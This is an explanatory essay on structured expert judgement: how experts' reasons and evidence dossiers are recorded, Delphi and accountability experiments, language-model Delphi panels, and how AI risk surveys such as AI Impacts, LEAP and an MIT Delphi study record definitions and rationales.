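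The critics, De Vries and van de Wal (2016), also tried to rebuild the pooled quantiles from the individual answers. In *Response to commentary by J. L. Bamber, W. P. Aspinall and R. M. Cooke*, they say they asked the original authors for details without success. They then used the answers and weights in the published supplement, but could reproduce neither the performance-weighted nor the equally weighted results. They suspected an error in either the tables or the pooled figures, but allowed that they might have overlooked something.

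The critics may have used the wrong formula. They expected the equally weighted result to be a simple average of the experts' answers, but Bamber and Aspinall had averaged the experts' probability distributions and taken the quantiles of the result. Suppose one expert thinks that every value from 0 to 10 is equally likely, and another thinks the same of every value from 0 to 30. Their 95% quantiles are 9.5 and 28.5, which average 19. But the 95% quantile of the averaged distribution is 27, because almost all the probability of a high value comes from the second expert. Anyone who checks the published figures by averaging quantiles will therefore find a mismatch even if the tables are correct. This may not explain everything the critics found, but a short worked calculation in the supplement could have settled the question.

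The critics made a clearer mistake about the weights when they wrote in 2015 that these reflected the experts' ratings of their own expertise. Bamber and colleagues replied that they had collected the self-ratings but never used them. The methods section of the 2013 article had already explained that the weights came from the seed questions, so publishing a procedure doesn't guarantee that readers will understand it.

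De Vries and van de Wal also proposed combining the answers with equal weight for every expert, which gave a 95% quantile of 53 cm. Bamber and colleagues objected that this amounted to averaging quantiles, a method that failed their test of statistical accuracy in 18 of 33 panels. (Hemming's slides give 18 as the number that passed, so one of the counts is wrong if both cover the same studies.) More complete records would not have ended this dispute, because it is about which formula is best.

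The individual data showed that only five of the 13 experts had more than a negligible weight, and that the high Antarctic figures came from a few people with very high estimates and fairly large weights. The credibility of the 84 cm figure therefore depended heavily on whether those few had good reasons, but neither side discussed any individual expert's reasons. Bamber and Aspinall interpreted the rise in West Antarctica's upper figure, from 10.5 mm a year in 2010 to 16.9 in 2012, as evidence of a growing view that part of the ice sheet could become unstable this century. That is plausible, but with so few influential experts, one or two changes of mind could have produced much of the increase. The experts' reasons would show whether they had instability in mind.

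Bamber and Aspinall's next study left a fuller record. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise from structured expert judgement* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) drew on 22 experts, who met in two panels and answered 16 seed questions. The researchers deposited the responses and preparatory materials online. They also asked the experts how the ice sheets' contributions depended on one another, instead of assuming the correlations themselves. With 5°C of warming, using the experts' answers about dependence raised the 95% quantile for the ice sheets' contribution by 2300 to 966 cm, compared with 823 cm if the three ice sheets were independent.

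Two of the 22 experts had the same kind of problem as D in the invented example. One used different definitions of the processes the panel was judging, and confirmed this when the researchers asked. The other misread the baseline, which made their answers systematically different from everyone else's, and there was no time to correct them. The researchers removed the affected judgements and said so in a footnote. Removing an answer avoids the error but also loses whatever that person knew.

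The researchers also used the experts' rationales to support their interpretation of the numbers, such as the view that a large change in ice flow was unlikely in the next century with 2°C of warming. A later analysis of the project, *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections of Future Sea Level Rise* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022), identifies the buttressing of ice sheets by floating ice shelves as the dominant uncertainty in Antarctic ice flow this century. Scientists therefore have a specific reason to revisit the estimates if new measurements change what they believe about buttressing.

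### Reasons composed after the number

A rationale may not describe how the expert reached the number, because people can be wrong about their own reasoning. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

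An expert may write 20% because they anchored on that figure in the last report, then look through the dossier and sincerely cite the best study that supports it.

Critics thought Nisbett and Wilson had claimed too much. Smith and Miller (1978) replied that the useful question is when people can report their reasoning accurately, not whether they can. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people report more reliably on what they are thinking about during a task than on reasons they try to reconstruct later. An expert who has calculated a failure rate from a log also has a good reason for their judgment, unlike a shopper choosing between identical stockings.

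The problem affects some audit tasks more than others. An outsider can judge whether an argument supports a number even if the expert thought of the argument after choosing the number. D's calculation would reveal the confusion between one year and ten no matter when D wrote it down. Revising an estimate is riskier. If A's 20% came from an old report and not from the test log, correcting the log should not change A's belief. An analyst who lowered the figure because of the correction would be adjusting it for a source that never influenced it.

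Cooke and Goossens want at least a draft rationale at the elicitation session. This is safer than the MRC protocol's approach of asking for reasons once the numbers are final. Experts can also keep their calculations so that someone else can rerun them. Organisers could go further by asking each expert, during the session, what number they would give if their main source turned out to be wrong. If the number barely changes, the source mattered less than the rationale implies. Later analysts could also use the second number as a starting point for a revision, though it would still be a guess about how the expert would respond to real news.

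### Knowledge that is hard to write down

An experienced engineer may notice that a motor sounds wrong without being able to explain how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Ignoring every judgement that lacks a full written argument would lose some of this knowledge.

An expert who can't explain a judgement can still describe where it comes from. A reader who sees "I have inspected about 40 of these barriers, and this one is in worse condition than most" learns how much experience lies behind the number and whether it is the relevant kind, but can't check the inference. Seed questions are more useful for that, because if the engineer has judged other barriers well, an outsider has some reason to trust the next judgement, even without an explanation.

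But a good score doesn't help with the other tasks. When a source is overturned, nobody but the expert can tell how much an unexplained judgement depended on it. The organisers have to ask again, and if the expert has retired or died, they can only discard the number or keep it with a warning.

### When the compiler has a stake

The dossier can be biased even if every expert reasons well. In the flood-barrier example, suppose the operator compiled the dossier and left out the consultant's report and the journal article. B and C might then have relied on the test log, as the others did, and given lower figures. An outsider who checked the rationales against the dossier would be able to trace every judgement to a source and would find nothing wrong.

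In health care, a company often prepares the evidence for judgements about its own drug. It can influence the result without hiding anything, by choosing which earlier trials count as comparable and which outcomes go in the summary or an appendix. Companies also hold unpublished data, and outside experts can't tell when it has been left out.

SHELF's main safeguard is that the experts review a draft of the dossier and can point out missing studies. This should work well for published research that somebody on the panel knows, but less well if the company also chose the panel. The organisers also still decide which additions are relevant. Outsiders could challenge those decisions if the organisers published the experts' suggestions and gave a reason for each one they rejected. If the organisers also did a systematic literature search and recorded the search terms and exclusions, an outsider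 could repeat the selection instead of relying on the experts' memories.

Outside reviewers provide another check. NICE has an independent academic group critique a company's submission, which can include looking for evidence that the company left out. The *Reference Case Methods* article recommends recording conflicts of interest and including experts who did not help to develop the exercise. It also calls for uninvolved experts to review the elicited judgements. This review could miss a biased dossier if the judgements looked plausible, so reviewers should also see the evidence, preferably before the panel meets.

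Protocols that let experts find their own evidence, such as the classical model and IDEA, depend less on the compiler's choices. If an IDEA panel saw the dossier only after making its first estimates, an outsider could compare the first and second estimates to see whether the experts moved towards the answer that suits the compiler. The experts might have moved because the evidence was good, so the outsider would still need to know their reasons.

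## Do shared evidence and written reasons improve the judgements?

Documenting sources and arguments is neither necessary nor sufficient for accurate judgements, but it might change them, because the experts read the same evidence, think about how to justify their numbers and see one another's arguments. Researchers have tested these effects, though seldom with a full SHELF, classical model or IDEA exercise.

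### Exchanging reasons

Most of the experiments on sharing reasons use the Delphi method, which the American research institute RAND devised in the 1950s. Panellists answer anonymously in rounds and receive a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The summary can contain averages, reasons or both, so researchers can vary what panellists see and keep everything else the same.

In *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996), Gene Rowe and George Wright asked people to forecast economic and political events under three conditions. In one, participants answered again without seeing anything about the others' forecasts. In another they saw means and medians, and in the third they saw other people's reasons but no averages. Accuracy increased in all three conditions, even the one without feedback.

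Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, report that accuracy improved most when participants saw reasons. Participants were then less inclined to change their forecasts, but the changes they did make tended to bring them closer to the truth. They made larger changes after seeing averages or no feedback, but those changes did not tend to help. This makes sense because participants can evaluate a reason, whereas an average shows them only that others disagree, not whether the others know something they don't.

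The Great Barrier Reef study had no control group, and the improvement without feedback suggests that some of its gains came from participants reconsidering their answers.

Other experiments give weaker or mixed support. Rowe and Wright cite a 1974 study by Best as some evidence that averages plus reasons can work better than averages alone. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) reports that in a 2005 experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl, feedback of either statistics or arguments improved accuracy compared with no feedback. But in a 1982 study by Boje and Murnighan, feedback that included some written arguments didn't help. Rowe and Wright think that the panellists and the task made it hard for any feedback to work. They may be right, although almost any negative result could be explained that way.

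Delphi's overall record provides little evidence on whether sharing reasons improves judgements. Rowe and Wright count 12 studies in which Delphi panels were more accurate than an average of people who never interacted, two in which they were less accurate, and two ties. However, most laboratory versions used students and gave panellists only averages. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend giving panellists everyone's reasons, not just those of people with extreme answers.

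A later experiment shows that written reasons can do little to improve judgements. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) recruited 252 people online to answer ten yes-or-no questions about the near future. Each person gave an answer, a reason and a confidence level. They then saw between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons, which the researchers had collected earlier from different people. In every case, two-thirds of these answers contradicted the participant's own.

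In the conditions where people changed their minds most, they changed only slightly more than one answer in ten. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly balanced out. Neither the number of other answers nor the variety of reasons had a significant effect on accuracy.

The design made improvement difficult. On eight of the ten questions, most participants were right at first, and the researchers then showed those people a two-to-one majority for the wrong answer. In a real panel, the majority would more often have been right. The experiment tested whether people could tell good arguments from bad ones when the majority view was not a reliable guide, and on balance they couldn't. It didn't measure the effect of seeing reasons, because every participant saw some.

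Spoken discussion has produced more impressive results. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) compared a crowd of 5,180 people with small groups that had to reach a consensus. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 individual answers. The researchers also simulated seven simple rules the groups might have used to combine their members' numbers. None explained the groups' accuracy, which suggests that members did more than average their estimates. However, the four groups came from a separate laboratory experiment, so they may have differed from the crowd in other ways.

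People may not have to talk to get this benefit. Rowe and Wright review six comparisons of Delphi with the nominal group technique, in which panellists discuss their first estimates aloud and then revise them in private, much as in IDEA. The nominal group technique did better in two studies, Delphi did better in one, and the other three found no notable difference. A project that can't hold a meeting therefore has no strong grounds to expect worse estimates if its experts exchange reasons in writing.

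### Having to justify a judgement

Writing a reason could also help the writer, even if nobody else on the panel reads it. Psychologists have studied a similar effect in research on accountability, the expectation of having to explain oneself to someone. They distinguish process accountability, which means having to justify how one reached a judgement, from outcome accountability, which means having to answer for whether it turned out right.

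Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed experiments on accountability and found that it improves thinking only under certain conditions. People are most self-critical when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and how they reached their answer, and whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience thinks, they tend to shift towards that view. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for ways to defend what they said.

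An expert who must write a rationale for unknown reviewers meets most of these conditions if the organisers announce the requirement at the start. Someone who learns of it after giving a number has a motive to defend that number, so a late request produces a less faithful record and may also fail to improve the judgement. Requiring a rationale also works less well if the expert knows which answer the client wants.

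Having to justify a judgement can make it worse. Lerner and Tetlock describe experiments in which people who expected to justify a prediction gave more weight to irrelevant details about the case. A conscientious expert with a long dossier could likewise give weight to six studies when only two deserve it.

A large forecasting experiment gives only partial support to the preference for process accountability. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be held accountable for their process, their accuracy, both or neither over ten months. Accountable forecasters did better than the others, but those accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. However, process accountability led people to share their knowledge more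 effectively, which made the people who read their comments more accurate.

This suggests that rationales may help readers more than writers. It also supports using Cooke's scores and written reasons together, since the scores hold experts accountable for accuracy. Forecasters in the tournament had ten months to learn from their scored results, an opportunity that experts on a one-off panel don't have.

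The repliCATS project at the University of Melbourne used the IDEA protocol to collect people's predictions about whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies, along with their reasons. *Predicting and Reasoning about Replicability Using Structured Groups* (Bonnie Wintle and colleagues, 2023) reports how five groups of five people judged 25 findings from the social and behavioural sciences for which replication results already existed. The participants classified 84% correctly, and those who drew on a wider range of reasons were more accurate.

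The last result is encouraging but has more than one possible explanation. Writing about many considerations may have improved people's judgements, or more knowledgeable people may have had more to write about. Everyone used the same procedure, so the study can't show how accurate they would have been without giving reasons. The correlation could still be useful to an outsider, because a narrow rationale might indicate a poor estimate whatever the cause.

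### The cost of common evidence

The closest thing to a direct test of giving people a dossier is a Delphi experiment by RAND researchers. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, asked groups 20 general-information questions and gave them the usual feedback, the median and quartiles of the first answers. When the researchers also supplied a relevant fact, accuracy increased by a statistically significant amount and people changed more of their answers. Telling individuals where their own answers ranked within the group had no such benefit.

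A single relevant fact is much less evidence than a dossier would usually contain. The researchers also knew the answers to their questions, so they could judge whether a fact would point people in the right direction. People compiling a real dossier have to choose evidence without knowing the answer.

Sharing evidence also has a drawback. Yaniv (2012) describes an estimate as the sum of the truth, random error and a constant bias. Averaging reduces the random error but not a bias that everybody shares.

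As with a shared anchor on an IDEA panel, the loss depends on the correlation ρ between the experts' errors. If each expert's error has a variance of σ², the average of n experts has a variance of σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. With ten experts and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.55σ², about the same as for 1.8 independent experts. Recruiting more people barely helps, since even an unlimited number with this correlation would only match the variance of two independent experts.

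It would be a mistake to conclude that organisers should keep the correlation as low as possible. Suppose that each expert's error has a common part with variance C, which everyone shares, and an independent private part with variance V. The correlation is then C/(C + V), and the variance of the average is C + V/n. Here are three invented cases for a panel of ten:

| | Common part (C) | Private part (V) | Each expert's variance | Correlation | Variance of the average |
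|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dossier | 10 | 90 | 100 | 0.10 | 19 |
| Good dossier | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0.33 | 12 |
| Dossier with a misleading figure | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.60 | 32 |

The good dossier raises the correlation between experts' errors but improves the average, because it corrects private mistakes without adding a common one. The misleading dossier cuts each expert's own error variance from 100 to 50 but makes the average worse. An organiser who checked only whether individual experts had improved would approve of both dossiers. The effect on the average depends mainly on whether the dossier introduces an error that the experts would not otherwise have shared.

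This is a reason to put effort into the dossier's quality, especially for large panels. A large panel has less to gain from shared evidence, because averaging would already remove most of its members' private errors, but a misleading figure in the dossier would do it just as much damage.

Evidence that everyone has can also dominate the discussion. Bolger and colleagues list this among the known problems of groups, citing Garold Stasser and William Titus. In Stasser and Titus's 1985 experiment, groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student president. When every student had all the information, more than four-fifths of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided his good points among the students, so that nobody saw all of them at the start, fewer than a quarter did. The groups could have identified the best candidate by pooling what they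 knew, but they talked mostly about what everyone already knew.

Psychologists call this arrangement of information a hidden profile. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups that had to pool their information were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members had all of it from the start.

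A dossier could make a panel more or less likely to discuss evidence that only one expert knows about. If experts send in such studies when they review the draft, as SHELF asks them to, the organisers can share them with the whole panel before the meeting. If the compilers include only well-known evidence, the panel may spend the day discussing it, and an expert with an unpublished result may never mention it. Collecting reasons privately before the discussion would help, because the facilitator could see which points only one person had raised.

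Asa Palley and Jack Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, propose a mathematical remedy. They ask each person to give an estimate and to predict the average of everyone else's estimates. The difference between the two helps separate what people know privately from what they all know.

In a simplified version, the shared evidence points to a value s and expert i's private evidence points to tᵢ. Each expert gives the private evidence a weight of w, so the estimate is

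xᵢ = (1 − w)s + wtᵢ.

To predict the others' average, the expert has to guess what their private evidence shows. The expert's best guess is xᵢ, since the others' evidence should on average point to the truth and xᵢ is what the expert believes the truth to be. The prediction is therefore

zᵢ = (1 − w)s + wxᵢ.

Subtracting the average of the predictions, z̄, from the average of the estimates, x̄, and rearranging gives

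t̄ = x̄ + (x̄ − z̄)/w,

where t̄ is the average of the private evidence. Suppose that a report everyone has read suggests 10, the private evidence averages 20 and w is 0.5. The average estimate is 15 and the average prediction is 12.5, so t̄ = 15 + 2.5/0.5 = 20. In a large group, an ordinary average counts the report once for each person who read it. The analyst can now count it only once and move the combined estimate from 15 towards 20.

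Palley and Soll found that their pivoting method could significantly outperform a simple average. It requires people to be reasonably good at predicting one another's estimates, and the analyst must make an assumption about w. SHELF, the classical model and IDEA do not include these predictions, although experts could provide them quickly.

### A Delphi panel of language models

Researchers can ask a language model the same question again, without the influence of an earlier dossier, by starting a new session, which they can't do with an expert who has read it. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used this approach in a procedure called Scalable Delphi. Their usual panel has five members, all run on the same model but instructed to take different professional backgrounds, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. Each member gives an estimate and a reason, a mediator (also a language model) summarises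 the answers without recommending one, and the members then revise theirs.

Lorenz and Fritz measured accuracy with three benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) for AI systems that find or exploit weaknesses in software. The panel had to predict one system's success rate from the results of others. Lorenz and Fritz varied how much the panel knew about the systems, from anonymous scores to full descriptions. A member that saw only anonymous scores could only guess that the missing number continued the pattern, while one that also saw names and descriptions could infer that the system was probably weaker than one of the others and stronger than another.

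The estimates improved as Lorenz and Fritz added evidence, and their correlation with the true rates was between 0.91 and 0.98. On the Cybench benchmark, the average error was 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 4.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. When the same models had to recall the rates without any other systems' results or descriptions, their errors were 18.9 and 13.4 points.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the 2019 ice-sheet elicitation by Bamber and colleagues. Adding post-2018 observations to the briefing lowered GPT-5.1's median estimates by 11% to 28%. With high warming, for example, the median for 2300 fell from 1,178 mm to 941 mm. The panel responded to the new evidence, but nobody will know for centuries whether it responded by the right amount.

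Another test shows how a shared document can lead most of a panel to the same error. Lorenz and Fritz reused an evidence sheet from a human study of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. The sheet said that 30% of victims pay, and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. The question asked for the average ransom across successful attacks. The human experts took this to mean the average among victims who pay, as the study intended. Four of the five members of each model panel instead started from the average across all victims, 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every member's estimate for the least capable AI system was within 6% of $550,000.

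The exchange between rounds then made one panel worse. Only one Opus member had started near $550,000, and it lowered its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after reading in the mediator's summary that one estimate was notably higher than the rest. The corresponding GPT member kept its estimate and wrote that the others had probably mixed the size of a ransom with the chance of payment. The Opus panel's written reasons never mentioned the $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the calculation only in the longer text that the model generates before its answer.

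Giving the members different backgrounds did not make them very independent. In a test based on the same study, members with different backgrounds running on one model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while members with the same background running on two different models differed by 4.8 points. After the mediator's summary, the difference fell to 0.5 points on one model but only to 4.4 points across two. Five members who agree after two rounds may therefore be little better than one.

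Evidence may not help people as much as it helped the models. Most of the benchmark scores were new to the models, whereas an expert has usually read much of a dossier already. Experts on a panel also differ in what they know and where they learned it, while five copies of a model have the same training. People get tired, skip pages and care about their reputations. However, evidence might help people more in one respect, by reminding them of studies they have forgotten.

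Lorenz and Fritz sorted the written reasons from the ransomware study into 11 patterns, such as citing a technical limit or admitting uncertainty. The human experts' estimates moved closer together between rounds, but only 0.6% of their reasons mentioned the panel's average, so they were apparently influenced by the others' numbers without recording it. Across the human and model panels, knowing which patterns a reason contained explained only about 2% more of the variation in the estimates.

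### Questions nobody can score yet

Researchers can measure accuracy only on questions whose answers can be checked. Dalkey notes in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that RAND's later experiments used information that people could readily verify, and that accuracy, where it could be checked, increased over the rounds. Answers also converge from round to round, but they could be converging on the same mistake. In *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, Meijering and Tobi (2016) tested two kinds of feedback on real experts. They measured drop-out, changes of opinion and agreement, none of which shows whether the experts' answers became more accurate.

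A panel improves through exchange only if its less accurate members change their judgements more than its more accurate ones. This depends on someone being close to the truth and having a reason that others can recognise as good. Rowe and Wright cite a 1971 study by Jolson and Rossow, who asked computing staff and naval personnel factual questions. Accuracy rose over the rounds when the questions were in the panellists' own fields and fell when they were not. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* (2016) likewise reports that the accuracy of groups who revise their answers depends heavily on the type of question.

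*Improving the Reliability of Judgements* describes expertise as the product of long, deliberate practice, as in chess. People can't practise on an unprecedented event, so nobody is an expert on one in the way a hydrologist is an expert on floods, though people may know a great deal about its possible causes. A panel can still use that knowledge to correct misread questions, faulty arithmetic and overlooked studies, because nobody needs to know the answer to find those errors. The experiments give much less reason to think that a panel will recognise the better of two competent arguments about such an event.

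Rare events are hard to score even when they have happened before. Suppose a panel gives a probability of 1% to each of 100 independent events whose true probability is 3%. The chance that at most one of them happens is

0.97¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.03 × 0.97⁹⁹ = 0.19.

So about one time in five, the panel would appear to have been right even though it had understated every risk by a factor of three. Testing whether a dossier or an exchange of reasons had corrected such an error would require several hundred comparable events, but for most of the disasters that governments worry about there are only a handful.

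## What do AI risk surveys and panels record?

Human extinction is an extreme case of the scoring problem, because there are no past examples and nobody could check a forecast of it afterwards. If AI researchers put its probability at 10%, a reader can judge that figure only by how the survey defined the outcome, what the respondents knew and why they chose their numbers. Four projects differ widely in how much of this information they record. AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute collect forecasts from large groups. Teams from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and SaferAI ran Delphi studies.

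### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016 the research project AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 1,580 in the title answered the fourth survey in December 2024. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, 21 months after the evidence cut-off.

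Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, describes the sample. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six venues in 2023, and 2,052 people replied, about 10%. After removing those it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Some of these researchers will have had evidence about unreleased systems that nobody else in the sample had.

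The best-known question is how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

The definition behind these figures covers more than extinction, although they are often shortened to "the chance of extinction". Two respondents could both give 10%, one thinking of everyone's death and the other of a world where people live on under the control of machines. A median doesn't show which outcome each person had in mind or the reasons for their answer.

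The 2016 survey used a looser definition, asking respondents for the chances of five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports medians of 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, from best to worst. These add up to only 80%, although the outcomes cover every possibility, because the middle answer for each outcome can come from a different person. The published figures therefore don't describe what any single respondent believed.

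The 2016 survey also included an excerpt from an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Respondents answered three questions about the argument, including whether it pointed to an important problem. An excerpt like this ensures that people assess the same argument, but it leaves out the opposing arguments and the data that an evidence dossier would cover.

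AI Impacts checks its results mainly by asking about the same thing in more than one way. According to its *FAQ*, everyone who completed the survey answered two of four differently worded questions about outcomes similar to extinction. In 2023 the median was 5% for three wordings and 10% for the fourth. This is useful evidence that the result doesn't depend on a single wording, but it doesn't test the respondents' reasoning, because someone can apply the same bad argument to both questions.

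Some of the surveys' questions could later serve as seed questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the combined forecasts in 2023 gave several AI milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028, including building a website that processes payments from scratch and writing a song that people can't tell from a popular musician's new work. After 2028, analysts could check whether respondents who judged the milestones well had given different probabilities of extinction from those who judged them badly. Cooke's critics would object that predicting software is a poor test of predicting the end of humanity, and the objection seems strong here, but analysts would still learn more about the respondents' calibration than anyone knows now.

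*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. A dossier could not fix this, because the problem is who responds. These researchers might expect powerful AI sooner than their colleagues do, but it is harder to guess whether they would also think it more dangerous.

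### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer a new set of questions in each wave. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and included AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people whose past predictions were unusually accurate).

LEAP's definitions of harm are much narrower than those of AI Impacts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines a global catastrophe as an event in which over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years, and a "major harm event" as one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% probability of an AI-driven major harm event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

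For many questions, the panel also had to assume a particular rate of progress. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities of an AI-related global catastrophe:

| By the year | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
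| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the rapid figure is more than 12 times the slow one.

The scenarios remove one source of disagreement. Suppose that these two futures were the only possible ones, and that two experts agree with the figures for 2100. One thinks that rapid progress has a probability of 10%, and the other 90%. If the survey had asked for a single probability of catastrophe, the first would have said

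0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%,

and the second

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%.

They disagree only about how fast AI will improve, but they would appear to disagree about how dangerous it is. A SHELF panel might discover this in discussion, whereas LEAP's numbers alone can show it.

LEAP also collects written rationales, and the institute summarises them by contrasting the arguments of people with high and low forecasts. For one summary, the institute divided each person's probability of an AI-related catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk this century to AI. People who attributed a high share to AI argued that it is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it, while those who attributed a low share thought the main non-AI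 routes were substantial risks in their own right.

Part of that disagreement may be about what counts as "AI-related". If a war kills a billion people and both sides used AI to plan it, one forecaster might count it and another might not, so they could give different answers even if they expected the same wars. A reader would be unlikely to suspect this from the medians but could see it fairly easily in the rationales.

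Other rationales name evidence that a reader can check. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Forecasters who expected an early restriction cited the AI company Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, and enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. A later reader can check what regulators did with those powers and revise the forecast if the argument turned out to be wrong.

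The summary doesn't link arguments to individual forecasts or give the number of people who made each argument. It also doesn't specify what background information the panel received or whether everyone had to write a rationale. The institute publishes the question details and a longer analysis of the rationales on the panel's website.

Even a survey that lasts a few weeks may not have a single evidence cut-off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, which began on 20 April 2026. One question was about the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The research organisation METR measures this, and its figure when the wave began was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result for a preview of Mythos. Only people who responded after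 that result appeared could have used it, and a reader would need the date of each response to identify them.

The ninth wave closed two days before the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models on 12 June, so its forecasts about restrictions don't reflect the suspension. Readers can work this out because the institute published the closing date. The suspension also didn't count as a restriction under the question's terms, because Anthropic had already released both models.

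Exact wording also let outsiders correct one of LEAP's results. In an earlier wave, the institute had asked experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed the rapid scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as if it were the probability of rapid progress. Readers, including a critic who writes as titotal, objected, and the institute changed the report, according to the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The two figures can differ widely, since an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario is also certain that most of the panel won't.

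The institute reports a median for each group, so an expert's track record doesn't affect the weight of their answer. The superforecasters provide a comparison group with demonstrated skill, although on other questions. LEAP's short-term questions could serve as seed questions for everyone, as long as they don't depend on a scenario. The panel also forecast the losses from cybercrime that Americans would report to the FBI in 2026, but it made separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress by 2030, so nobody will know which to score until then.

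### The MIT Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human goals. The survey ran online in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) completed all three. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, except in a question about their top concerns. The number who claimed expertise in a risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

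The experts all read the same definition of each risk and used the same five-level severity scale, which runs from negligible to catastrophic and gives examples for ten areas of harm, such as deaths, financial loss and privacy. Catastrophic harm means more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses or something comparable, such as a global loss of privacy. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among the five levels to show how bad they expected the harm to be over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming business as usual and then assuming that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk.

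This is careful guidance on what the questions mean, but Saeri and colleagues don't describe giving the panel any summary of evidence about the answers. An expert on fraud had to supply their own figures for how much fraud there is.

Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval reflects how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how uncertain the experts themselves were, so it would shrink with a larger panel even if each member were just as uncertain.

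The instructions for giving reasons are less clear than those for rating severity. Saeri and colleagues write in one place that experts gave ratings and rationales in each round, and in another that first-round rationales were optional. The published excerpts come from the second and third rounds and from the question about top concerns.

Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the panel's ratings, the other experts' anonymous comments, and a summary of those comments. The published example for severity covers the risk of AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. It includes an AI-written summary and 12 comments under the heading "Reasoning". As many as 125 panellists had claimed expertise in that risk. Some may have commented under the other heading, but most of the ratings in the histogram probably had no written explanation.

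Showing the original comments was a sensible precaution. When Lorenz and Fritz ran a panel of language models, a summary singled out one estimate as unusually high, and the member who had given it, the only correct one, abandoned it. Experts in the MIT study who distrusted the summary could read the original argument in the comments. Some evidently did, because they replied to one another. One complained that others had overlooked how often users deliberately provoke a chatbot into producing toxic content.

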